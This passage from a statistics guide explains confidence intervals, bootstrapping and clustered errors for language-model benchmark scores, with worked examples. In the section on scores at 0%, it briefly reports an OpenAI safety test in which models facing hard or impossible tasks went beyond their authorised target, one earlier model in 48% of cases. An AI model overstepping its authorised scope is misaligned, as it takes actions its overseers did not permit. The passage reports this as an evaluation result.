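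The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids the normal approximation altogether. Its lower limit is the accuracy at which a model would get k or more items right in exactly 2.5% of tests, and its upper limit is the accuracy at which a model would get k or fewer right in 2.5% of tests. Both limits are quantiles of beta distributions, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1:

lower limit = 2.5% quantile of Beta(k, m − k + 1)

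upper limit = 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, m − k)

For a perfect score, the upper limit is 1 and the lower limit solves pᵐ = 0.025. With 20 items the lower limit is 0.832, because a model with that accuracy would get all 20 right once in 40 tests. The Clopper-Pearson interval has at least 95% coverage for every value of p. Because k is a whole number, coverage is usually above 95% and the interval is wider than necessary. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, 2001) call it "wastefully conservative" unless the evaluator insists on guaranteed coverage of at least 95%.

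A Bayesian evaluator starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which accuracies were plausible before the test. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Multiplying it by the binomial probability of the result gives the posterior distribution:

p given k correct ~ Beta(k + 1, m − k + 1)

The 95% credible interval runs from the 2.5% quantile of this distribution to the 97.5% quantile. Given the prior and the result, p has a 95% probability of lying in this range, a statement the other methods don't justify for their intervals. The Clopper-Pearson limits use almost the same beta distributions, but the lower limit counts one fewer right answer and the upper limit one fewer wrong answer, so their interval is always wider.

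| Method | 18 of 20 correct | 20 of 20 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.769 to 1.031 | 1 to 1 |
| Wilson | 0.699 to 0.972 | 0.839 to 1 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.683 to 0.988 | 0.832 to 1 |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 0.696 to 0.970 | 0.839 to 0.999 |

The last three methods nearly agree. For a perfect score, the Beta interval excludes 1 because it cuts 2.5% from each end of the posterior. Brown and colleagues avoid this in their own Bayesian interval by setting the upper limit to 1 in that case.

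The choice of method matters less as the test set grows. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) compares the intervals for a score of 0.88. With 30 cases, the Wald interval runs from 0.763 to 0.996 and the Wilson interval from 0.719 to 0.955. With 300 cases, the Wald interval runs from 0.843 to 0.917 and the Wilson interval from 0.838 to 0.912.

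### Simulated coverage

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data, where they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they generated 200 sets of right-or-wrong scores at each test size (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000 simulated tests. For every test, they calculated intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5% and counted how often each method's interval contained the true accuracy. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds, and the coverage hardly changed.

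With 100 items, the 95% Wald intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and their coverage was worse with fewer items. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the test items, also had coverage that was too low. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had coverage close to the stated level at every test-set size, while the Clopper-Pearson interval's coverage was too high.

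The paper calls the Wald result "fairly catastrophic", which seems too strong for 100 items. By its calculation, an interval with 92.5% coverage should extend 1.78 standard errors on each side, so an evaluator who uses 1.96 and gets 92.5% coverage is off by about a tenth of the interval's length. The failure is much more serious with 10 items, or with 100 items and a very high score.

The design also favours the Bayesian interval, because the simulated accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes. This guarantees that its average coverage is 95%. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with accuracies clustered around 50%, 83% and 17%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide on small tests, but the problem faded quickly as they added items. They also fixed the accuracy at 50%, 80% or 95% and simulated 3,000 tests at each value, with much the same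 results.

Anglin simulated samples of 10 to 250 cases at six true proportions from 0.5 to 0.95, focusing on the higher accuracies that language models often reach. At high proportions and with fewer than 50 cases, the Wald interval's coverage was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or less. The Wilson, Agresti-Coull and Clopper-Pearson intervals all did much better.

### Scores close to 100%

An average over many accuracies hides where the Wald interval fails. The binomial formula gives the exact coverage at any one accuracy. For a test of 100 items, the coverage of three intervals labelled 95% is:

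| Population accuracy | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93.3% | 94.1% | 96.7% |
| 90% | 93.2% | 93.6% | 95.6% |
| 95% | 87.7% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| 98% | 86.6% | 94.9% | 98.5% |
| 99% | 63.3% | 92.1% | 98.2% |

In the bottom row, the model gets all 100 items right in 37% of tests. Each of those tests gives a Wald interval of zero width at 100%, which misses the population accuracy. As the population accuracy approaches 100%, a perfect score becomes almost certain and the coverage of the Wald interval falls towards zero.

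When the Wald interval misses, it also tends to be too high. At a population accuracy of 95%, it misses in 12.3% of tests. In nearly all of these (11.8% of tests), the model made two mistakes or fewer and the whole interval lies above 95%. An unusually good result makes the score too high and the error bar too short.

Adding test items doesn't steadily improve the Wald interval's coverage. Brown and colleagues calculated that coverage for a proportion of 0.005, which is equivalent to an accuracy of 99.5%. It rises slowly to 94.5% at 591 items, then drops to 79.2% at 592. A model with this accuracy makes exactly one mistake in about 15% of tests of that length. The interval calculated from one mistake reaches down to 99.5% with 591 items, but with 592 it is slightly narrower and stops just above 99.5%, so it misses the true accuracy in all of those tests. Coverage recovers to 94.8% by 953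 items and falls to 85.2% at 954.

Smaller jumps occur at ordinary scores. With 100 items, the Wald interval's coverage falls from 95.2% at an accuracy of 89.4% to 91.1% at 89.3%. Textbooks often allow the Wald interval if the expected numbers of right and wrong answers are both at least 5, or in some versions 10. Brown and colleagues show that even on very large tests, the worst-case coverage is at most 87.5% with the threshold of 5 and 92.6% with the threshold of 10.

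Wilson's interval also covers the true accuracy too rarely in some cases, but over a much narrower range of accuracies. When the expected number of mistakes is about 0.18 (an accuracy of 99.8% on 100 items), coverage falls to roughly 84%, because a single mistake produces an interval that lies entirely below the true accuracy. Brown and colleagues fix this by calculating the upper limit from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, when there are only a few mistakes.

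Scores near 100% have become common. Vals AI's *AIME*, a leaderboard for a high-school mathematics competition, ended in April 2026 with a top score of 98.13%, and the company no longer tests new models on it because performance has saturated. In *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark and 100% on ExploitBench. For a score of 100% on m items, the Wald interval has zero width whatever the value of m. The Wilson lower limit is m/(m + 3.84), which is 72% for ten items and 99.96% for ten thousand.

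The same problem arises at 0%, which matters for safety tests, where the score may be a rate of bad behaviour. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. By the Clopper-Pearson method, zero failures in m independent trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3.7/m. This upper limit is 3.6% for 100 trials and falls below 1% at 368 trials.

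*Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of how AI systems respond to a single test scenario, reports Wilson intervals because many of its results are at or near 0 or 1. It uses 30 runs for each combination of model and condition, so the interval is 0.886 to 1 for a behaviour that appeared in every run and 0 to 0.114 for one that never appeared.

### The dispute over the central limit theorem

Miller recommends calculating standard errors from the central limit theorem for language-model tests in general. The theorem applies to any score with a finite variance, as long as there are many independent questions, so it also covers partial credit, for which the binomial methods don't work. The standard error is the square root of the variance that Kallus and McInerney use for a finite evaluation set, which is calculated from the spread of the per-item scores. It is almost identical to √(a(1 −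 a)/m) for right-or-wrong grades and smaller for fractional grades. If every answer earned exactly half credit, the scores wouldn't vary, and the general formula would correctly give zero, while the binomial formula would give √(0.25/m). Miller found that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models had mistakenly applied the binomial formula to F1 scores. The central limit theorem approach also extends to grouped questions and to differences between two models.

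Bowyer and colleagues accept that methods based on the theorem work well with thousands of items, and they "do not disagree" that such methods are usually sufficient when their assumptions hold. But they argue that nobody can say in advance how many items are enough, and that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large tests. SciPy, a free Python library, calculates all three. They add that new benchmarks are often small because expert questions are expensive, and that big benchmarks often consist of small parts. FrontierMath, for example, had about 300 problems in 23 categories, and some categories had fewer than three problems.

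The two sides are therefore closer than their recommendations suggest. With 800 of 1,000 items correct, the Wald interval runs from 77.5% to 82.5% and the Wilson interval from 77.4% to 82.4%, a negligible difference. With 998 of 1,000 correct, the Wald interval runs from 99.5% to just over 100% and the Wilson interval from 99.3% to 99.9%, so the highest error rate is 0.5% in the Wald interval and 0.7% in the Wilson interval. Miller's condition of "a large number of questions" omits the number that matters most for right-or-wrong scores, the smaller of the counts of right and wrong answers.

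A separate objection to the Bayesian interval is that it depends on the prior. Brown and colleagues recommend the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which gives more weight to accuracies near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. Both priors are meant to be neutral, but for 20 correct answers out of 20, the lower limit is 0.839 with the uniform prior and 0.883 with the Jeffreys prior. Brown and colleagues consider the Jeffreys limit too optimistic in this case, and their modified interval replaces it with the Clopper-Pearson limit of 0.832.

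A strong prior can affect the estimate far more. Suppose an evaluator expects the model to perform like earlier models and uses a Beta(100, 20) prior, which is about equivalent to 100 right answers on 120 earlier items. If the model then answers all 20 new items correctly, the posterior mean is only 120/140, or 86%.

Bowyer and colleagues use the uniform prior so that the test results, rather than the evaluator's expectations, determine the error bar. They grant that an informative prior can shorten the interval, but this is safe only if the prior is accurate, which evaluators seldom know. In their tests with accuracies that didn't match the prior, the Bayesian intervals generally covered at least as well as the Wald intervals. The interval also depends less on the prior as the amount of data grows. For a score of 164 out of 200, switching from the uniform to the Jeffreys prior moves the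 interval by only about 0.2 percentage points. The objection that the interval depends on the prior is therefore serious for very small tests, for perfect scores, and for any prior that the evaluator doesn't disclose.

### How many items a test needs

To plan a test, an evaluator can turn the standard error formula around. For a 95% interval that extends h on each side of the score, the approximate number of items is

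m = 3.84 × a(1 − a)/h²

For an expected accuracy of 80% and a half-width of 5 points, the test needs m = 3.84 × 0.16/0.0025, or about 246 items. The table gives half the width of the 95% Wilson interval, in percentage points, and the lower limit for a perfect score.

| Items | Score of 50% | Score of 80% | Score of 90% | Score of 95% | Lower limit if all are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20.1 | 16.8 | 13.7 | 11.4 | 83.9% |
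| 50 | 13.4 | 10.9 | 8.5 | 6.6 | 92.9% |
| 100 | 9.6 | 7.8 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 96.3% |
| 200 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 98.1% |
| 500 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 99.2% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 99.6% |
| 5,000 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 99.9% |

On small tests with high scores, the interval extends much further below the score than above it. For 19 of 20 correct, it extends 18.6 points below and 4.1 points above.

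The simple formula also underestimates the sample size needed when accuracy is close to 100%. Anglin calculated the sample sizes needed for Agresti-Coull intervals with a half-width of 5 points. At 80% accuracy, the required size is 245, almost the same as the formula gives. At 95% accuracy, it is 93, while the formula gives 73.

These numbers apply to one model's score. Miller's advice that a new test should have at least 1,000 questions comes from a calculation about detecting a three-point difference between two models.

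### Choosing an interval

All of these methods assume that the m items are independent. Related questions, or several attempts at the same question, make the intervals too narrow. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), intervals that accounted for repeated trials under the same conditions were typically about four times as wide as Wilson intervals that ignored the repetition.

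When items are independent and graded right or wrong, Wilson's interval is the best default at any test size. It needs no prior, and its coverage is close to 95% except when the true accuracy is very near 0 or 1. Brown and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or the Jeffreys interval for up to 40 items. Above 40, they prefer the Agresti-Coull interval because it is simpler and gives nearly the same answer, but simplicity matters less now that software does the calculation.

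The Clopper-Pearson interval is the better choice when too little coverage would be a serious problem, such as when a developer must show that a failure rate is below a safety limit. A Beta interval suits an evaluator who wants to give the probability that accuracy exceeds some threshold, or who has earlier results worth including, but the prior should be reported with the score. The Wald interval is adequate if the test has several hundred items and the model got at least a few dozen right and a few dozen wrong. When items can earn partial credit, the evaluator should use Miller's general formula, with the same caution about small tests and scores near the maximum.

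## Bootstrapping the test items

The bootstrap recomputes a score on thousands of artificial test sets, each made by drawing items at random from the real one, to estimate how much the score would vary. It needs no derivative or standard-error formula, so it works for most scores a program can calculate. For plain accuracy, though, it only reproduces the binomial error and has the same faults near 100%.

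The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on all m items and record the grades.
2. Draw m items from the test set with replacement, so that some items come up twice or more and others not at all.
3. Recompute the score on this resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, typically 10,000.
5. Take the standard deviation of the recomputed scores as the standard error, and the range from their 2.5% quantile to their 97.5% quantile as the 95% interval.

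Suppose a test has five items and the grades are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, for a score of 80%. One resample might consist of items 3, 1, 3, 5 and 2, whose grades are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, for a score of 60%. On a test of 200 items, a typical resample leaves out about 73 items and repeats others in their place.

Ideally, the evaluator would draw many fresh test sets from the population of items, but only one is available. The bootstrap treats that test set as if it were the population. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, calls this the plug-in principle, which means substituting an estimate for something unknown. He also warns that the resampled scores centre on the observed score, not the true one. If the 200 items happened to be easy, the resamples will be easy too, so the bootstrap gives an error bar but doesn't make the score itself more accurate.

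The bootstrap keeps the model, prompt, grader and recorded answers fixed, so it needs no further calls to the model. The spread of the recorded grades across items includes both answer noise and item noise, so the interval is for population accuracy. The interval leaves out training variation, because measuring that would require resampling the training data and retraining the model.

The delta method failed because accuracy is a step function of the model's parameters. The bootstrap never changes those parameters. It changes only how many times each item counts:

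resampled accuracy = (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₘhₘ)/m

Here hᵢ is the recorded grade on item i and wᵢ is the number of times the item appears in the resample. Accuracy is linear in these weights. Even when the score is more complicated, the evaluator only has to recompute it for each resample and doesn't need its derivative.

### For accuracy, the answer is binomial

If the model got a fraction a of the items right, each draw in step 2 picks one of those items with probability a. The draws are independent, so the number of right answers in a resample follows the Binomial(m, a) distribution exactly. Dividing by m gives the bootstrap distribution of accuracy, whose standard deviation is √(a(1 − a)/m), the plug-in binomial standard error. An evaluator can read the quantiles from a binomial table without drawing any resamples. Wang shows that the same holds for the difference between two models on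 the same items, where the numbers of wins, losses and ties in a resample follow a multinomial distribution.

For 164 right answers out of 200, the standard error is 2.7 points and the percentile interval runs from 76.5% to 87.0%, almost the same as the Wald interval. For 18 out of 20, the percentile interval runs from 75% to 100%. It improves on the Wald interval because it can't go past 100%, but its lower limit is well above the Wilson lower limit of 69.9%.

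The bootstrap fails when a model answers every item correctly. If the model gets 20 out of 20 right, every resample also contains 20 right answers, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues saw bootstrap error bars collapse this way on a 15-question mathematics competition. A model with a population accuracy of 95% gets a perfect score on 36% of 20-item tests, and the interval misses the true value on all of those tests. By the binomial formula, the percentile interval's coverage at that accuracy is only about 64%.

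Miller notes that OpenAI's evaluation software bootstraps the standard error of the mean. He considers this unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated, and he is right for plain accuracy.

### More resamples or more items

Two evaluators with the same 200 grades will get slightly different bootstrap intervals because they draw different resamples. With r resamples, the relative simulation error in the bootstrap standard error is about 1/√(2r), which is 2.2% for 1,000 resamples and 0.7% for 10,000. For the model with 164 right answers, the standard error of 2.7 points is uncertain by about 0.06 points with 1,000 resamples and 0.02 with 10,000.

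The ends of a percentile interval need more resamples because they depend on the few most extreme scores. Hesterberg asks how many it takes for the true 2.5% quantile to fall between the 2.25% and 2.75% points of the simulated scores in 95% of runs. This requires

1.96 × √(0.025 × 0.975/r) ≤ 0.0025

and so about 15,000 resamples. He recommends 10,000 for routine use, and more when a decision is close. Bradley Efron, who invented the bootstrap, had suggested in 1993 that 200 were enough for a standard error and 1,000 for an interval, but computing was much more expensive then.

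Extra resamples don't reduce the 2.7 points themselves; only more items can. If all 20 grades in a test set are perfect, even a million resamples would give an interval of zero width.

Small samples also make the bootstrap standard error too small. For an average of m items, it is √((m − 1)/m) times the standard error from the usual formula, which divides by m − 1. The difference is negligible for 200 items, but it matters when an evaluator resamples separately within small categories to keep the number of items in each one fixed. In an example from Hesterberg, a British government department surveyed welfare fraud with two people in each stratum, so its bootstrap standard errors would have been too small by a factor of √½, or 29%. A benchmark with two questions per category has the same problem, and with one question per category this kind of resampling produces no variation.

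### Percentile, basic and BCa intervals

The percentile interval in step 5 is the most common way to turn resampled scores into a range. It doesn't depend on the scale of measurement, so taking the logarithm of its endpoints gives the interval for the logarithm of the score. It also extends further on the side where the resampled scores have a longer tail, which provides about a third of the correction needed when the scores being averaged are skewed.

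The basic interval, which Hesterberg calls the reverse percentile interval, uses the resamples to estimate the error of the observed score a and then subtracts it. If q₁ and q₂ are the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the resampled scores, the interval runs from 2a − q₂ to 2a − q₁. This corrects for a score that is too high or too low by a constant amount on average. But it also flips the interval, so when the data are skewed, it reaches further in the wrong direction. For 18 right answers out of 20, it runs from 80% to 105%. Hesterberg advises against using it in practice.

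The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval, which Efron published in 1987, changes which quantiles the evaluator takes. The bias correction depends on the share of resampled scores that fall below the observed score. The acceleration allows for a standard error that changes with the true value. BCa doesn't correct for the narrowness of bootstrap intervals on small tests.

The job-search company Indeed tested BCa in simulations published in July 2026 and found no measurable difference for accuracy. For Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, BCa raised coverage by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, for example from 94.3% to 94.8% with 200 items and five answers per item. Each gain was within the simulation's margin of error, but BCa helped in every setting. The acceleration is estimated from the same items, so it is least reliable on small tests, where a correction would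 be most useful.

The choice of interval matters more for averages of very skewed quantities, such as the cost of completing a task. Hesterberg simulated samples from an exponential distribution to find how many observations each interval needed for its error rate on each side to be within 10% of the intended 2.5%. The percentile interval needed about 2,400 and the basic interval more than 8,000. The best method, the bootstrap t, needed 101. It computes a standard error for every resample and finds the quantiles of the resample's error divided by that standard error.

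### Scores without a simple formula

The bootstrap is most useful for scores that are not plain averages, such as the F1 score, although the delta method also gives F1 an error bar. To bootstrap F1, an evaluator resamples the test items, keeping each item's outcome (true positive, false positive, false negative or true negative), and recomputes F1 from the new counts.

Bowyer and colleagues tested this on simulated data. They drew the true shares of the four outcomes from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which treats every combination of shares as equally likely, and generated tests of the same sizes as in their accuracy simulations. They then compared percentile intervals from 10,000 bootstrap resamples with intervals from a Bayesian method. The Bayesian method adds one to each of the four counts, draws plausible shares from the Dirichlet posterior and computes F1 for each draw. The bootstrap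 intervals contained the true F1 less often than their stated confidence level, while the Bayesian intervals' coverage stayed close to that level.

The design again favours the Bayesian method because its prior matches the simulated data, but the bootstrap would fail without that advantage too. If a test yields 10 true positives and no errors, F1 is 1 in every resample that contains a true positive, so the bootstrap interval has zero width. The Dirichlet posterior gives an interval of 0.76 to 0.99. In the earlier F1 example, which has 100 items, the two methods' intervals differ by only about 0.01 at each end. The Bayesian method is the better choice for F1 on small tests, and either works on large ones.

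Ratios tend to have lopsided distributions, which the percentile interval handles better than a symmetrical error bar does. In a medical example from Hesterberg, 55 of 3,338 people with high blood pressure developed heart disease, compared with 21 of 2,676 with low blood pressure, a ratio of 2.10 between the two rates. The percentile interval for this ratio runs from 1.31 to 3.70, while 1.96 bootstrap standard errors on either side give 0.89 to 3.31, a range that includes 1, which would mean no difference. An evaluator who divides one model's failure rate by another's will often face the same choice between intervals, because failures are rare.

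Medians are harder to bootstrap. With an odd number of items, the median of a resample is always one of the observed values, so the bootstrap distribution is concentrated on a few values that depend on a handful of items near the middle. Hesterberg finds that the percentile interval is still reasonable, because its ends usually fall on or next to the values that an exact method would give. The bootstrap fails completely for a maximum, such as the longest task that a model completed, because no resample can contain a longer task and about 63% of resamples contain the same one.

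Leaderboards based on head-to-head votes fit a rating to each model so that the differences between ratings predict which model wins. Chatbot Arena bootstrapped the error bars on its ratings by drawing votes with replacement and refitting the ratings each time. Wang objects that a single error bar per model combines its matches against every opponent. Two similar models may differ from each other much more consistently than either differs from the rest, and separate error bars can't show this. Recording the difference between two ratings in each resample solves part of the problem, but the ratings still mix direct matches with matches against other models.

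For a composite of several benchmarks, the evaluator resamples each benchmark separately, keeping its number of items fixed, and recomputes the composite. A weighted average of accuracies doesn't need the bootstrap, because its variance is the sum of the benchmarks' variances, each multiplied by the square of its weight. The bootstrap is worthwhile when the composite involves ranks, ratios or a fitted curve.

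### Several answers to each item

Many evaluators run a language model k times on each item, which gives them mk graded answers. They can resample these in three ways:

- Draw whole items and keep all k answers to each.
- Draw items, then draw k answers with replacement from those recorded for each drawn item. This is the two-level bootstrap.
- Pool all mk answers and draw from the pool as if they were independent.

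Pooling answers is a mistake whenever some items are harder than others, because answers to the same item are then not independent draws from the population. Miller points out that the ordinary standard error fails on pooled answers for this reason, and bootstrapping them doesn't help, because it also requires independence.

The two-level bootstrap, which resamples answers as well as items, counts answer noise twice. Resampling whole items already captures that noise, because each item's average grade depends on which k answers were sampled.

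Let B be the variance of the pᵢ across items and W the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so that B produces item noise and W produces answer noise. On a large test, the three methods give these variances for the overall score:

whole items: (B + W/k)/m

two-level: (B + W/k + W(k − 1)/k²)/m

pooled answers: (B + W)/(mk)

The first is the correct variance when the target is population accuracy. The table applies the formulas to the three models from the first section, each with an accuracy of 82% on 200 items, now with five answers per item:

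| The 200 items | Whole items (correct) | Two-level | Pooled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model always solves 164 and never solves 36 | 2.7 points | 2.7 points | 1.2 points |
| It always solves 140, never solves 12, and solves 48 half the time | 2.2 points | 2.3 points | 1.2 points |
| It solves every item 82% of the time | 1.2 points | 1.6 points | 1.2 points |

Indeed simulated a model with a true accuracy of 70%, running 2,000 trials with 5,000 resamples each. With 200 items and five answers per item, drawing whole items gave 95.2% coverage. The two-level bootstrap gave 98.9%, and its intervals were 31% wider, as the formulas predict. This difference was close to the worst case, because the simulated items hardly differed in difficulty and almost all the variance came from the answers. When a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails each item, the two methods give almost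 the same results.

Indeed also tried taking the most common of the k answers to each item and bootstrapping those. With five answers per item, coverage fell to zero at 200 items. A majority vote is usually more accurate than a single answer. For example, if three answers are each independently right 70% of the time and there are only two possible answers, the majority is right 78% of the time. The intervals therefore centered on the accuracy of the vote instead of the accuracy of a single answer. Voting is appropriate only if the product will also use the majority answer.

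An evaluator who wants benchmark accuracy should keep every item once and resample only the answers within it. This requires at least two answers per item. With k answers per item, the resulting standard error is too small by a factor of √((k − 1)/k), so it is 11% too small for five answers and 29% too small for two. Multiplying by √(k/(k − 1)) corrects it.

For accuracy, Indeed found that a normal interval based on each item's average grade worked as well as resampling whole items, with 94.7% coverage and almost the same width. It still recommends the bootstrap to anyone who wants a single method, because the same code works for other metrics. That is a good reason for a team that reports many kinds of scores to use it, as long as someone checks for small tests and perfect results.

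### An example: METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the bootstrap for a score that is not an average. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes an expert time t, the predicted chance of success is

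1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

The tasks come in families of related tasks, so METR (2026) resamples families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. It recomputes the task weights for every resample and bootstraps each model separately. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

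That interval covers variation in which families and tasks METR happened to include, and in how the model's attempts turned out. Resampling holds fixed the model, its scaffold, the estimated human time for each task and the shape of the curve. In March 2026 METR removed an unintended penalty term from its curve fitting that had affected its earlier results. Resampling could not have revealed this mistake, because every refit would have included the same term.

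Resampling at several levels probably makes the interval somewhat too wide, for the same reason that the two-level bootstrap does. Resampling the attempts should add little to this excess width, because attempts at the same task often all succeed or all fail. For example, among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

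The upper limit is less reliable than the lower one. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Resampling can repeat the long tasks in the suite but can't add new ones. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, the new estimates generally fell within the old intervals. That is mildly reassuring, but only 73 of the tasks were new, so the old and new estimates were based largely on the same evidence.

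## Grouped questions, repeated answers and paired comparisons

Binomial and ordinary bootstrap intervals are usually too narrow when several questions refer to the same passage, or when the model answers each question more than once, because those grades tend to be positively correlated. Correlation is useful when two models take the same test. Both models tend to miss the same questions, so comparing their grades question by question can cancel much of the noise from differences in question difficulty.

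### Questions that come in groups

Suppose the 200 questions in the running example cover 50 passages, with four questions on each. The model answers all four questions correctly on 41 passages and none on the other nine, for a total of 164 correct answers. Its grade on one question about a passage therefore determines its grades on the other three. The test is in effect a sample of 50 passages, and the standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18/50), or 5.4 points, twice the 2.7 points that the binomial formula gives for 200 independent questions.

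Most groups are less uniform than this. The clustered standard error, a technique from the social sciences, handles anything in between. The evaluator subtracts the observed accuracy a from every grade h and adds up the results within each group to get a total T. With G groups and m questions,

clustered standard error = (1/m) × √(T₁² + T₂² + … + T_G²)

This works because the groups, unlike the questions, are independent draws, so the variances of their totals add up. Squaring a group's total gives the squared deviation of each question from a, plus a product for every pair of questions in the group. The ordinary standard error includes only the squared deviations. If the grades in a group are unrelated, the products average out to zero and the two standard errors agree, but if the grades tend to match, the products are mostly positive. In the example, T is 4 × 0.18 = 0.72 for 41 passages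 and 4 × (−0.82) = −3.28 for the other nine, and the formula gives 5.4 points again.

Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM repeats each grade-school mathematics problem in several languages. The last column gives the number of independent questions that would give a standard error equal to the clustered one.

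| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,800 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

Miller concludes that the intervals for reading comprehension in the Llama 3 report are probably too narrow.

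When all groups have the same size g, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (g − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two grades in the same group. MGSM has ten versions of each problem and its variance grows by a factor of about 3.5, so ρ is about 0.28. Even with this modest correlation, its 2,500 questions give only about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

The clustered formula needs a fair number of groups. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped tests in which each model had an overall accuracy θ, drawn from a uniform distribution, and an accuracy on each group that varied around θ. The amount of variation depended on a random parameter d, which made the correlation between two grades in the same group 1/(1 + d). With little data, both the clustered and the ordinary normal intervals contained θ less often than their stated confidence level. Only the intervals from a hierarchical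 Bayesian model contained θ as often as stated at every test size.

That model estimates θ and d together. The evaluator draws 10,000 pairs of values from the prior, weights each pair by the probability of the observed number of right answers in each group given that pair, and resamples the pairs according to their weights. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the resampled θ values are the ends of the interval. The calculation took at most a fifth of a second.

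As in Bowyer and colleagues' other simulations, the design favours the Bayesian model. They also tried other distributions of θ and fixed accuracies, and the model's coverage stayed close to the stated level. But in the tests with fixed accuracies, d still came from the distribution that the model assumes, so these tests are a weaker check on how well it works when difficulty varies between groups in unusual ways.

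The clustered normal interval is already quite good with about a hundred groups. Zhou and colleagues simulated tests of 99 problems with five attempts at each, matched to three of the models they had evaluated. Each problem is a group, and its attempts are the members. The interval contained the population accuracy in 92.7% to 94.9% of the simulated tests.

### Several answers to each question

The formulas for bootstrapping repeated answers used B, the variance across items of the model's chance pᵢ of a correct answer, and W, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Averaging k independent answers to an item divides its answer noise by k but leaves pᵢ unchanged, so the overall score on m items has a variance of

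(B + W/k)/m

Extra answers shrink only the second term, while extra items shrink both.

Miller works through a case where the pᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. B is then 1/12 and W is 1/6, so going from one answer per item to k answers multiplies the variance by (1 + 2/k)/3. Two answers remove a third of the variance, four remove half, and no number of answers can remove more than two thirds. On 200 items, the standard error falls from 3.5 points with one answer to 2.9 with two and 2.5 with four, and it cannot fall below 2.0.

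An evaluator can estimate B and W from as few as two answers per item. Suppose a model takes the 200-item test twice. It gets 150 items right both times, 22 wrong both times, and 28 right once, for an accuracy of 82%. When k is 2, W is half the share of items on which the two answers have different grades, so it is 0.14/2 = 0.07. The item averages (0, ½ or 1) have a variance of 0.1126. This includes W/2 = 0.035 of answer noise, and subtracting that leaves B = 0.0776. The two targets then have different standard errors:

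- For population accuracy, it is √(0.1126/200), or 2.4 points.
- For benchmark accuracy, B drops out and it is √(0.07/400), or 1.3 points.

Treating the 400 answers as independent gives a standard error of √(0.82 × 0.18/400), or 1.9 points, which is too small for population accuracy and too large for benchmark accuracy. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, 95% Wilson intervals based on pooled answers contained the population accuracy only 60% to 72% of the time and the benchmark accuracy at least 99.6% of the time.

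Subtracting W/k is easy to forget and matters most when B is small. Wang tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using five answers per problem to estimate the item noise in the difference between two models. Without the correction, the typical error was 70%, and adding problems didn't help because every problem contributed the same bias.

The split is also useful outside error bars. Two agents can have the same accuracy even though one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails on different tasks each time. A developer can find and fix the first agent's weak spots, or avoid using it on those tasks, but can do neither with the second. Princeton University researchers make this point in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to proposed guidance on running benchmarks. They ran every task five times and recommend making repeated runs a basic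 requirement.

Messing extends the decomposition to prompts by adding terms for the wording and for its interactions with the items. This treats the wordings as interchangeable draws, so the task, answer format and level of reasoning must be the same across all of them.

### How many answers per question

The benefit of repetition depends on the ratio of W to B. The ratio is 2 in Miller's example, but the median was 0.34 for the models that Zhou and colleagues ran on programming problems. Even endless repetition would have narrowed the median model's interval for population accuracy by only 14%, and by 23% for the model whose answers varied most. The models ran at a fairly low temperature of 0.3, and a higher one would probably have made repetition more useful.

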